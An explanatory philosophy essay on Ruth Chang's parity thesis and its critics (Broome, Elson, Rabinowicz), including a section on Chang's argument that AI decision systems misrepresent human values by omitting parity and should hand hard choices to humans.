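# Objections to Ruth Chang's parity thesis and what they imply for AI decision-making

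## Chang's case for a fourth value relation, and for building it into AI

A person choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher may find that law offers more financial security, that philosophy offers more intellectual excitement, and that neither career seems better overall. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary does not settle the choice. A comparison is hard in this sense when neither option seems better and a small improvement to one does not change that. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some think that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, but that we cannot tell which. Others think that the careers cannot be compared, or that "better" is too vague a word to yield a verdict. Ruth Chang, who holds the Chair of Jurisprudence at Oxford, thinks that the careers can be compared and that they stand in a relation most people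 have overlooked, which she calls parity. Two things are on a par when they are comparable, neither is better, and they are not equally good. Chang also argues that AI systems leave this relation out and will misrepresent human values as long as they do.

Parity conflicts with trichotomy, the assumption that if two things are comparable, the first must be better than, worse than or as good as the second. Lengths follow this pattern, since one plank must be longer than, shorter than or the same length as another. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that philosophers have carried the pattern over from quantities to values without much reflection, and that all the usual explanations of hard comparisons depend on trichotomy.

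Comparisons of value also need a respect in which to compare. It makes no sense to say simply that Mozart is better than Michelangelo, because he might be better at chess, better at spelling or more creative. Chang calls what matters in a given comparison the "covering consideration". It can be a single quality, such as creativity, or little more than a list. "Goodness as a career", for example, might just stand for salary, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for family life. The covering consideration has to stay fixed throughout an argument, or the argument proves nothing.

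In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang answers the objection that trichotomy is true by definition because "incomparable" means "neither better nor worse nor equal". She imagines two people fishing, one of whom comes from a community that recognises only "better" and "worse". When the other says that their two fish are equally good, he is baffled, because he assumes that if neither fish is better, they can't be compared. He seems to have missed something, and the disagreement seems to be about more than a word. If so, our ordinary idea of comparability does not come with a fixed list of relations. Two things are comparable when some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they stand to each other and not merely how they don't, and incomparable when none does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*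 concedes that "positive relation" has no sharp definition, but the story still makes it an open question whether there are three such relations or four.

### The small-improvement argument

Chang's case for a fourth relation proceeds by elimination, and it begins with an argument that none of the three standard relations holds in some hard comparisons. Applied to the two careers, the premises are these:

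1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.

Suppose the two original careers were equally good. Anything better than one would then be better than the other. The better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career, so it would also have to be better than the philosophical career, which contradicts premise 3. The original careers are therefore not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better.

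Chang named this argument, but its reasoning is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a hint of it, about preferences, in Leonard Savage's 1954 work. Derek Parfit, Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later applied it to value or to moral requirements.

One might doubt that anyone could know premises 1 and 3. Perhaps we can say only that we are unsure how two such different careers compare. Chang's first reply uses cases in which the chooser can hardly be wrong. Suppose a cup of coffee tastes sharp and pungent, a cup of jasmine tea tastes warm and fragrant, and you judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. Nobody else can correct you about how things taste to you. The example shows that the three relations sometimes fail to hold, which is all the argument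 strictly needs, but it doesn't show that they fail for careers, because few people have that kind of authority over which career is better.

A more abstract version of the argument does not rely on verdicts about particular pairs. It starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than the philosophical one, then raises the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is better. It is hard to believe that a single dollar could take the legal career from worse to better, so there must be some salary in between at which it is neither. The careers are not equal at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would take it from worse to better.

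### The chaining argument

The careers could still be incomparable, and most philosophers who used the small-improvement argument before Chang concluded that such options are. She needs a second argument to rule out incomparability.

Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Chang compares Mozart with a very bad sculptor, whom she names Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable, even though one composes and the other carves. Chang thinks that improving Talentlessi slightly in one respect of creativity, and changing nothing else, could not make him incomparable with Mozart. So small a change might affect how the two men compare, but it seems too small to make them incomparable. The slightly better sculptor is therefore also comparable with Mozart, and so is each slightly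 better sculptor after him, until the series reaches Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, and since none of the three standard relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

Chang limits her premise about small steps to cases in which the relevant respects can trade off against one another, as salary and pleasant surroundings do in a career. The premise can fail where they can't. Suppose that we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that we call one state of affairs better only if someone gains and nobody loses. If your well-being is listed first and mine second, the states (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. But raising your well-being in the second state by a single point makes it (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so one small step has made the two states comparable. The premise also faces difficulty when a series of small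 raises eventually brings in a new value. A lawyer whose pay climbs from $82,000 to $515,600 has at some point become rich, and this may matter to the comparison in a way that no earlier raise did. Chang answers that she needs only one series without such a jump, and that the sculptor example provides it.

Joseph Raz, a leading defender of incomparability, would reject Chang's chaining argument. His example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Raz calls such options incommensurable, by which he means it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value", as quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He uses "incomparable" for the same thing. (Chang uses "incommensurable" for the lack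 of a common unit of measurement, which two things may lack even when one is obviously better.) Raz published the example in 1986, well before the chaining argument, but anyone who shares his view must reject the argument's premise that no small step can destroy comparability. They can grant that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, but they must hold that somewhere in the series a slight improvement produces a sculptor whom we can no longer compare with Mozart at all.

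That sounds strange, but Chang has to accept something almost as strange. On her view too, small improvements alone bring the series to a stretch where Mozart is no longer better. The incomparabilist thinks comparability ends there, because no relation is left once better, worse and equal are ruled out. The premise will look obvious mainly to people who already suspect that there is a further relation. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, raises a similar worry, that the premise may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects instead that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as the paradox of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap".

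Chang may have a stronger case against Raz on choice. People seem to choose rationally between careers all the time, and it is not clear how they could if the careers were incomparable. Raz explains such choices with the example of a pear and a banana. He holds that wanting the pear is no reason to have it, so the want plays no part in comparing the two fruits. But once the comparison has failed, he argues, the want can make it rational to take the pear. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang replies that if the want mattered from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it did not, bringing it in changes the question.

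### What parity is like, and what a person can do about it

Chang's positive account of parity starts from an evaluative difference between two things. Lemon sorbet is tart and refreshing, while apple pie is sweet and comforting. The pleasures they give really do differ, but the difference does not favour either dessert. A thimbleful of sorbet would be worse than a generous slice of pie, but a decent bowl of sorbet is in the same neighbourhood of value as the pie and qualitatively very different from it. Chang thinks two options may be on a par when both conditions hold. Mozart and Michelangelo fit the description because both are creative geniuses, in utterly different ways.

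She then matches each relation with a response that suits it.

| How A and B relate | Does the difference favour one? | Size of the difference | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | More than zero | Choose A |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either |
| On a par | No | More than zero | Commit or drift |
| Incomparable | There is no difference, not even a zero one | None | "Plump": select arbitrarily, without guidance from reason |

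Parity also differs from equality in that it is not transitive. Pie with whipped cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. Chang allows that her conditions for parity need more detail before anyone can apply them mechanically. For example, two student essays may both earn a B, one original but badly developed and the other solid but derivative, and one may still be the better essay. Chang allows that someone has then drawn the neighbourhood too roughly.

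Chang distinguishes reasons that come from facts outside the will, such as the salary a job pays, from reasons a person creates through her own will. She calls the first kind given reasons. When given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can commit to one by putting herself behind one of its features, which creates a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may thereby make it true that she has most reason to be a philosopher, while someone just like her who commits to financial security may have most reason to practise law. Unlike a promise, a commitment does not need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it a moment later. Commitment cannot justify just anything, because given reasons limit what a person can will into being a reason. A person can also drift instead of committing, for example by taking the legal job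 because it is the path of least resistance or because it will please her parents. Drifting is rational too, but it does not create the new reason that commitment would have.

Chang's objection to Raz, that he counts the same thing twice, may also apply to her. Intellectual excitement already counted in favour of philosophy when the careers came out on a par, yet she lets it count again after a commitment. She answers that a reason is a fact together with its source, and that the same fact can ground one reason through its value and another through the will. Anyone who doubts that the will can be a source of reasons will still think she counts the excitement twice.

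### The argument about AI

Chang carries all this over to machines in an argument with three premises:

1. Human choices include cases of parity.
2. A machine that makes choices for people in line with their values must register those cases.
3. Current designs allow only three verdicts on a pair of options: "A", "B" or "either".

If all three are true, current machines cannot choose for us in line with our values. The argument applies to machines that make decisions, which Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, contrasts with a careers app that reports how similar people have fared in law and in graphic design and leaves the decision to the user. Bank algorithms already decide who qualifies for a mortgage. Chang proposes that machines recognise hard choices and bring in a human, who can then commit. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes an Oxford project she leads to build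 such systems.

Chang's premise about current AI designs has become more careful. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, wrote that AI assumes only two possibilities: one option is better, or the two are equal and you can flip a coin. *Human in the Loop!* grants that some sophisticated designs make room for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but argues that these would all permit an arbitrary selection, which Chang thinks parity never does. The abstract of her August 2026 lecture at the Australian National University, *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, likewise limits a system to selecting A, selecting B or choosing arbitrarily. The blogger Stephen Downes objected to the 2021 version that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. That is true but somewhat beside the point, since a system can weigh thousands of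 factors and still finish with one of three verdicts. A better objection is that the premise suits a system that maximises a single score more than it suits a chatbot, which can write a paragraph explaining why neither of two careers is better.

A critic can accept the description of current designs and still reject the claim that human choices include parity. Incomparabilists reject it, as does anyone who attributes hard comparisons to ignorance or vague words. On their views, there may still be something a machine should register, but it is not a fourth value relation.

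A critic can also accept parity but deny that a machine has to account for it. If law and philosophy are on a par for someone, a machine that assigns them to law has not given them the worse career, and by Chang's own account they could rationally have drifted into it. The critic can then ask why alignment should demand more than never choosing the worse option. The interviewer in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) put a version of this objection to her, suggesting that a machine without parity would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang replied with an analogy to well-meaning parents who pick their child's profession, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents had in mind. In a February 2025 talk at Oxford, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said that a machine might predict how someone would commit but cannot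 commit for them.

Both replies depend on commitment as well as parity. Someone who accepts that careers can be on a par, but doubts that people create reasons by an act of will, has less reason to care who makes the selection. Chang could instead make a simpler point that needs only the small-improvement argument. A machine that records the two careers as equal will treat a $1,000 raise as decisive for every client in the same position, even though the raise doesn't settle the choice for the clients themselves, so the machine gets their values wrong. A critic can reply that this mistake doesn't harm the client in any single choice, because the better-paid legal career is also on a par with philosophy and is therefore still permissible to choose.

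## Hard comparisons as vagueness or ignorance: Broome and other defenders of three relations

Some men are borderline cases of baldness, and counting every hair would not tell us whether the word "bald" applies to them. John Broome, an emeritus professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, thinks that "better" is vague in the same way and that hard comparisons are its borderline cases. On his view, it is indeterminate which of the three ordinary relations holds between law and philosophy, and they are neither on a par nor incomparable.

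Broome assumes a common theory of vagueness, on which a vague word has many sharpenings, or admissible ways of making it precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate otherwise. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), gives a simple model of how this could work for "better". His example compares two holidays, but careers will do as well. Suppose that only financial security and intellectual excitement matter, and that a career's score is α × security + excitement, where α is the rate at which we trade one off against the other. Our idea of a good career may not settle whether α is 0.5 or 0.6. Some invented scores show what follows:

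| Career | Security | Excitement | Score if α = 0.5 | Score if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 60 | 20 | 50 | 56 |
| Law with a raise | 62 | 20 | 51 | 57.2 |
| Philosophy | 20 | 42 | 52 | 54 |

Philosophy scores higher at one rate and law at the other, so it is indeterminate which is better. The raise improves the legal career at both rates, but philosophy still scores higher at 0.5. The model produces a hard comparison without a fourth relation. A defender of vagueness must reply to Chang's small-improvement argument that the premise that neither career is better isn't true, because one of them is better at each rate. We can say only that neither is definitely better.

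Chang objects that hard comparisons don't feel like borderline cases. She thinks we are about as willing to call a borderline man bald as not bald, but in a hard comparison we are inclined to say that neither option is better. Constantinescu (2011) doubts this in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*. Asked whether Quine or Wittgenstein was the better philosopher, we may lean towards Quine when we think of rigour and towards Wittgenstein when we think of insight. Reports of how a comparison feels probably won't settle the matter, and Broome's argument doesn't use them.

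### Broome's argument from vague edges

Broome starts from what he calls a standard configuration, in which one option, the standard, is held fixed and compared with a chain of options that get steadily better. Chang's series of legal careers with rising salaries is such a chain, with philosophy as the standard. The careers at the low end are worse than philosophy, those at the high end are better, and those in a middle zone seem neither better nor worse.

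Raz and Chang disagree about whether the careers in this zone are comparable. But they agree that, in at least part of it, all three ordinary relations definitely fail to hold. Call that part the gap. Suppose that a legal career paying $150,000 is in the gap, and that the gap's upper edge is vague, so that it is indeterminate whether the same career at $151,000 is still in the gap or is already better than philosophy. Broome's argument then runs as follows:

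1. It is false that philosophy is better than the $151,000 career, because philosophy is not better even than the same career on lower pay.
2. It is not false that the $151,000 career is better than philosophy, because that is indeterminate.
3. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. (This is the collapsing principle.)
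4. So the $151,000 career is better than philosophy, and was not a borderline case after all.

The same reasoning removes every other borderline case at the upper edge, and parallel reasoning removes those at the lower edge. A gap can therefore exist only if its edges are sharp, so that one particular dollar takes the legal career from definitely not better to definitely better. Broome finds that incredible and concludes that there is no gap and that the whole middle zone is vague, which would rule out both parity and incomparability.

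### The dispute over the collapsing principle

Broome originally supported the principle with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian still without one. The candidates are Exe and Wye, and you conclude that it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is greater. Plainly you should give the suburb to Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be plain unless Exe were the greater Australian. Chang replied that if the principle is true, your two conclusions can't both be right, and you don't know which to give up. There is also a simpler explanation of why Exe should get the suburb, which doesn't require Exe to be greater. Exe may be the greater of the two and Wye can't be, so Exe is the safe choice.

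Erik Carlson offered the best-known counterexample to the collapsing principle. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that definitely counts, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. It is false that Beth is better, since rhetorical skill certainly doesn't count against Alf, but it is not false that Alf is better. The collapsing principle therefore implies that Alf is better, although the case seems indeterminate. Broome replied in 2009 that Carlson had assumed, without showing, that what counts can be indeterminate in this way. Carlson did assume this, but the assumption is quite natural, and Broome's main ground for rejecting it was the principle in dispute.

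Broome's answer does not work against a later counterexample in Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014), where there is no doubt about what counts. Elson compares groups by how many tall men they contain. Group A has ten tall men, group B has ten tall men and one borderline-tall man, and group C has eleven tall men. It is false that A has more tall men than B, and not false that B has more than A. By the collapsing principle, B has more, so the borderline man must be tall. But the same reasoning implies that C has more than B, so he must not be tall. Elson concludes that the principle is false if there are borderline cases, because it leads to contradictions, and has nothing to apply to if there are none. If there are none, vagueness can't explain hard comparisons either.

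Gustafsson, in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018), denies that Elson has derived a contradiction but finds the principle implausible. His own counterexample compares two cavaliers who are alike except that one is bald and the other is borderline bald, where baldness makes a cavalier worse. It is false that the bald one is better, and it seems indeterminate whether the borderline bald one is better.

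Constantinescu, in *Vague Comparisons* (2016), tries to save the principle by limiting it to what he calls genuine comparative vagueness, meaning vagueness that would remain even if we made the underlying adjective precise. Suppose Cee scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal one, while Dee scores 75 on both. If we stipulated that anyone with at least 51 on each test is intelligent, both would definitely be intelligent, but it would still be unclear which is more intelligent. With Elson's groups, by contrast, a precise definition of "tall" removes all the vagueness, so on Constantinescu's view the principle was never meant to cover them. He says the same about Alf and Beth.

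The restriction deals well with Elson's groups, but it is less clear that it deals with Alf and Beth. We could set a precise threshold for being a good philosopher, one that both of them clearly meet, and still not have decided whether rhetoric makes Alf the better one. Constantinescu has to count that decision as part of making "good philosopher" precise. The restriction also weakens the original reason for believing the principle. Broome thought that the slightest asymmetry is enough to make one thing better, and Alf has a slight advantage over Beth.

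Carlson, and later Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, have pointed to a weaker principle that avoids Elson's counterexamples: if x is definitely not better than y, and y is not definitely not better than x, then y is definitely *at least as good* as x. Andersson and Herlitz defend this principle, which would still give Broome the result he wanted. The $151,000 career would have to be at least as good as philosophy, and nothing in the gap is at least as good as philosophy, so the career could not be on the gap's edge. But the principle rules out little besides cases on the border between "better" and the gap. Anyone who believes in a gap with vague edges already believes in such cases, so they have no reason to accept the principle.

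### What Broome relies on now

Broome has since given up much of this argument. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he accepts that Elson has shown that the collapsing principle is not universally true, and he finds no independent appeal in the weaker one. He still thinks the original principle may hold in ordinary cases, which would give it some weight as evidence, but he now rests his case mainly on two other considerations.

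One reason to favor vagueness is that hard comparisons seem to come in degrees. As the lawyer's salary rises through the middle zone, the legal career seems to come closer to being better than the philosophical one. Vagueness can explain this, because each raise makes law better on more sharpenings. If the middle zone is a gap, every legal career in it stands in exactly the same relation to the philosophical one. Broome admits that this isn't conclusive, since a believer in gaps might explain the degrees in some other way.

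His main argument concerns a series of choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student can leave on Monday by a fairly safe route, but he stays. On Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. If both journeys are in the gap, neither is worse than staying, so both of his choices seem permissible. Yet he seems to have gone wrong somewhere, because he ended up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one.

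Broome thinks vagueness explains why. On any sharpening, either the safe journey is better than staying or it isn't. If it is, the student was wrong to stay on Monday. If it isn't, staying is at least as good as the safe journey and so better than the dangerous one, and he was wrong to leave on Tuesday. He made a mistake on every sharpening, so he definitely made one, even though it may be indeterminate which choice was the mistake.

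Chang accepts that vagueness has this consequence and counts it against the view. In her own chapter of the 2022 collection, she calls such losses "normative leakage" and argues that rational people may incur them. Someone may turn down an investment banking job with a bonus for interior design, then later take a banking job without the bonus. On her view they need not have made a mistake, because people facing hard choices are free to change direction, even if they lose something by it. Her position has shifted somewhat since 2005, when she held, in a passage Elson quotes, that choosing design over the better banking job rationally prohibits choosing the worse one later. In 2022 she holds that only a commitment to design would have that effect.

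Broome's account is closer to Chang's than it looks, since it also allows the student to change his mind. If the safe journey was near the top of the vague zone, most of the fault may lie in Monday's decision to stay, and leaving on Tuesday may be a reasonable attempt to correct it. This fits a person who regrets the first choice better than one who looks back on years in design without regret and wants something different. Chang's account suits the second person better, but it applies equally to someone who switches overnight for no particular reason. Elson thought in 2017 that nobody had a convincing theory of these sequences, and neither side has clearly won the later exchange.

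### Elson's arguments without the collapsing principle

Elson rejects the collapsing principle but agrees with Broome that hard comparisons are vague. He offers two arguments that don't rely on that principle. The first, in *Heaps and Chains*, is against Chang's premise that no small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. Elson compares her chaining argument to a sorites paradox (paradox of the heap) about money. Someone with £1 is not rich, and giving £1 to someone who is not rich won't make them rich. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that someone with £1 million is not rich. Each step seems harmless because "rich" has no sharp boundary, but the conclusion is false.

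Chang tried to block the analogy by arguing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of any of the three relations. Elson replies that the two could be definitely incomparable even if sculptors lower in the series are borderline, just as a millionaire is definitely rich although "rich" has a vague boundary. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, Chang's premise about small steps may seem true only for the same reason as the premise about £1. If it is precise, some single step destroys comparability, and her premise merely denies what her opponent believes.

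Chang answered in a note to her 2022 chapter that "comparable" could hardly be vague unless one of the relations that make things comparable were vague too. Elson can agree, since a sculptor on the edge of incomparability would be a borderline case of "less creative than Mozart". He concedes, though, that he hasn't proved the chaining argument to be a sorites. We know that the argument about money goes wrong somewhere because we know that a millionaire is rich, but nobody knows in advance that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

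Elson's second argument is that we don't need another relation, because vagueness already exists and explains hard comparisons. Everyone should admit that some evaluative words are vague. Suppose that a king, a merchant and a pauper each give £5 a month to charity. The king is stingy and the pauper isn't. If the merchant is a borderline case of being rich, he must also be a borderline case of being stingy. Most evaluative comparisons also involve several considerations with no exact rate of exchange between them, and in the model of the two careers, that alone produces hard comparisons. Vagueness also explains why very different options are so rarely exactly equal, since their scores would have to balance on every sharpening. Elson accepts an awkward consequence of his view, which is that Alf and Beth count as a hard comparison too, although Beth is clearly not the better philosopher.

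Chang thinks that Elson has misdescribed the trade-offs. People who weigh liberty against equality differently are arguing for different conceptions of justice, not just proposing different ways to make a word more precise. Her main objection to treating hard comparisons as vagueness rests on the same idea.

### Chang's coin-flip test

In 2002 Chang described a game in which Jack and Jill sort people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile. Herbert is borderline bald, and both players know everything about his hair. Jack may as well flip a coin to choose a pile. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree, since each has only made a stipulation. Now suppose they must decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. Chang thinks a coin flip would be out of place here and that Jack and Jill would have something to argue about. If so, hard comparisons are not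 cases of vagueness.

By 2022 Chang had restated the point in terms of what an arbitrary stipulation leaves unsettled. Stipulating that Herbert is bald settles the question of whether he is, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves open how the two compare. Her test excludes outside considerations, such as a prize for deciding quickly, which could justify a coin flip in either kind of case. She uses the same test to argue that AI designs that allow for indeterminacy still leave out parity.

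Defenders of vagueness have mostly tried to explain the difference away. Robert Williams, whom Chang cites as a leading defender of the view that the world itself can be vague, holds that we settle indeterminate questions by judging "randomly and groundlessly". By Chang's account, he traces our discomfort in hard cases to the high stakes and to knowing that equally sensible people might have judged differently. Constantinescu also appeals to the stakes. It seems arbitrary whether a Jaffa Cake is a cake or a biscuit, but Britain taxes chocolate-covered biscuits and not cakes, so in 1991 the question became a matter for serious legal argument, even though it was as vague as before.

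Chang replies that the stakes can't be the explanation, because the same thing happens when they are low. A teacher who arbitrarily declares Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled which is more beautiful, even if no one cares much. Elson agrees that the stakes don't fully explain this. He argues that if Jack and Jill both accept that neither artist is more creative, it is hard to see what they could still be arguing about, and that anyone with a good argument that Mozart is more creative should stop calling the comparison hard. Elson adds a case in which two admissions officers have one place left and two candidates, one with better test scores and the other with more volunteering. The officers may reach a point where they can only pick arbitrarily, whether they were told to admit the best candidate or to apply a vaguely worded rule.

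Chang's test also seems to conflate two questions. A coin flip can settle which pile Herbert goes into, but not whether he is bald in the ordinary sense, which Chang herself says is indeterminate. Similarly, a coin flip could settle which career someone takes without settling which is better. The remaining difference is that we don't mind redefining "bald", whereas a new definition of "better career" wouldn't help someone decide how to live. That may be because "better" guides choice and "bald" usually doesn't. Chang responds that a defender of vagueness must then explain why stipulation fails for evaluative words, and she doubts that what they describe would still be vagueness.

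In her test, Chang also assumes that people who attribute hard comparisons to vagueness think an arbitrary choice is always permissible. Elson thinks so, but Broome doesn't. On his view, when it is indeterminate whether law or philosophy is better, it is also indeterminate whether one may choose law, so neither choice is definitely permissible. That is uncomfortable to tell someone who has to choose, but it means Chang can't refute Broome merely by showing that a coin flip would be wrong.

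### Ignorance

One can also keep the three ordinary relations without appealing to vagueness, by saying that comparisons are hard when we don't know which relation holds. Donald Regan defends a view of this kind, on which any two things are comparable in goodness. This view easily explains why a $1,000 raise doesn't settle the choice between careers. If we are very unsure how the careers compare, a small improvement to one of them won't make us much more certain.

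Chang's main reply is the case of the coffee and the tea, where there seems to be nothing you could be ignorant of. If you worry that the improvement to the tea was too slight to notice, you can make it larger. In *Hard Choices* she extends the point to more serious choices, such as one between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, where she thinks you have the same authority over which is worse. She also argues that choosing well requires practical certainty, not knowledge. On your way to work, you can be certain enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to keep going, but you would want to be far more certain that you hadn't left a baby in the car. Similarly, she thinks you can sometimes be certain enough that neither of two careers is better and that they aren't equal.

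The examples about taste are the most convincing. A year of headaches is harder to judge, because someone who has never had one must predict what it would be like. But your authority over your own tastes doesn't count against vagueness, because you may know exactly how both drinks taste to you and it may still be indeterminate whether one tastes better.

The ignorance view also implies that there is an exact salary at which law stops being worse than philosophy, even if nobody could discover it. Chang allows that baldness might have such a hidden boundary but finds one hard to believe in for careers. Some philosophers think that all vagueness is ignorance of hidden boundaries, so that a single hair separates the bald from everyone else. Chang would need to show them why careers are different.

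## Parity as opposite permissible preferences: Rabinowicz's model

Two people can know the same facts about law and philosophy, prefer different careers, and both be reasonable. Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, thinks parity consists in roughly this kind of reasonable difference in preference. Unlike Broome and Elson, he accepts that two careers can be on a par, but he thinks we can define parity in terms of permissible preferences rather than treat it as a basic relation.

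His definition belongs to the fitting-attitudes analysis, on which facts about value are facts about which attitudes are fitting. To be admirable, for example, is to be a fitting object of admiration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, many current defenders offer this as an account of what value is, not only of what evaluative words mean. The reasons for the attitude must lie in the object. A bribe may give you a reason to admire a bad painting, but it doesn't make the painting better. The idea of applying the analysis to comparisons goes back to Franz Brentano in 1889. Here the attitude is preference, so one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if we ought to be indifferent between them.

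### Gert's intervals

In 2004 Joshua Gert suggested that this analysis could make sense of parity if it used "may" as well as "ought". We rarely think our own preferences are the only rational ones, so we can distinguish preferences that are rationally required from those that are merely permitted. Gert gave each option an interval containing every strength with which one may rationally prefer it. One option is better than another if the bottom of its interval lies above the top of the other's. Options can be on a par when their intervals overlap.

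Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations – Old Wine in New Barrels*, shows that intervals can't represent some ordinary hard comparisons. Suppose law has the interval 40 to 60 and philosophy 45 to 65, and that a slight improvement to either career wouldn't make it better than the other. The improved philosophy career has to be better than the original one, so its interval must start above 65. But then it also starts above 60, which makes it better than law after all. Other numbers give the same result, because one of the two original intervals must end at least as high as the other, and the improved version of that career will be better than both originals.

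Rabinowicz traces the problem to Gert's treating each option separately, without specifying which strengths of preference may go together. Someone may care a lot or a little about a legal career, but either way they should care slightly more about the same career with a raise. Intervals also can't represent incomparability, and they make two options equally good only if both intervals shrink to the same single point. Gert's own definition of parity also implied that anything better than one of two options on a par is better than the other. This rules out the cases that led Chang to parity, in which a small improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other.

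### The 2008 model

In *Value relations* (2008), Rabinowicz replaced the intervals with whole rankings. He considers the set of all permissible preference orderings, meaning all the rankings of the options that a person may hold without error. Each ordering must be transitive, but it may contain gaps, where a person neither prefers one option to another nor is indifferent between them. The value relations are then defined as follows:

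| Relation | Condition on the permissible orderings |
|---|---|
| X is better than Y | Every ordering ranks X above Y |
| X and Y are equally good | Every ordering ranks them equally |
| X and Y are on a par | Some ordering ranks X above Y, and some ordering ranks Y above X |
| X and Y are incomparable | Every ordering has a gap between them |

Suppose there are just two permissible orderings of three careers:

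1. Philosophy, then law with a raise, then law.
2. Law with a raise, then law, then philosophy.

Law with a raise comes above law in both orderings, so it is better than law. Philosophy comes above both legal careers in one ordering and below both in the other, so it is on a par with each of them. All three premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true.

In Elson's model, a trade-off rate of 0.5 produces the first of these orderings and a rate of 0.6 produces the second. Rabinowicz regards the two rates as ways a person may weigh security against excitement, not as sharpenings of "better". On his view, it is definitely false that either career is better and definitely true that they are on a par.

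The model also allows many more relations than Chang's four. A person might prefer the first of two options, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap. The relation between the options depends on which of these four attitudes are permissible. At least one must be, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations.

| Permissible attitudes | Number of relations | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
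| Only one of the four | 4 | Better, worse, equally good, incomparable |
| Both preferences, with or without indifference or a gap | 4 | On a par |
| Any other combination | 7 | None |

Parity is therefore a family of four relations, and seven other relations are also non-standard. Carlson's philosophers Alf and Beth may be an example of one of the seven. If it is permissible to give rhetorical skill either some weight or none, then it is permissible to prefer Alf or to be indifferent, but not to prefer Beth. In that case Alf isn't better than Beth, and the two are neither equally good nor on a par.

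Some of the fifteen may never occur. If 0.5 and 0.6 are both permissible rates, 0.55 presumably is too. Law and philosophy get the same score at that rate, so indifference would also be permissible. If indifference is always permissible when both preferences are, two of the four kinds of parity disappear. Rabinowicz thinks it is often hard to decide whether conditions like this hold in general.

### Does preferring law mean judging it better?

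Rabinowicz originally understood a preference as a disposition to choose on the basis of weighing reasons. He credits Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud with an objection to this view. Suppose you judge that law and philosophy are on a par, and you prefer law. If preferring law involves judging it better, you have contradicted yourself. Worse, your judgement that law is better is false, since the careers are on a par. Parity would then amount to permission to make either of two false judgements.

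One reply keeps the original notion of preference. You can think the reasons for law are stronger on the weighting you have adopted, while recognising that another weighting, which favours philosophy, is just as justified. You then have no ground for judging that law is simply better. Someone who thinks their own weighting is the only correct one would make that judgement, but they wouldn't also judge the careers to be on a par.

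Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value relations revisited*, goes further and redefines preference. He treats favouring as an attitude to one thing at a time, such as liking or admiring, that comes in degrees. To prefer law to philosophy is then just to favour law more. You could do that without comparing the two, so the preference needn't involve a judgement about which is better.

Defining preference as favouring more also deals with some other problems. We don't literally choose between Mozart and Haydn, but we can admire one more than the other. Preferences also become transitive by definition, since "more" is transitive. This fits the common view that "better" is transitive because of what it means, whereas on the original account the transitivity of "better" depended on a norm against cyclical preferences. The drawback is that explaining why someone who favours law more should choose it now takes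 a further step.

Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements Objection*, argues that none of Rabinowicz's replies to the objection succeeds. He proposes defining parity by opposite preferences that are only "relatively" permissible, and defends this by distinguishing sufficient from decisive reasons for a preference. His proposal is still close to Rabinowicz's, so someone who accepts the objection may have to amend the analysis but need not abandon it.

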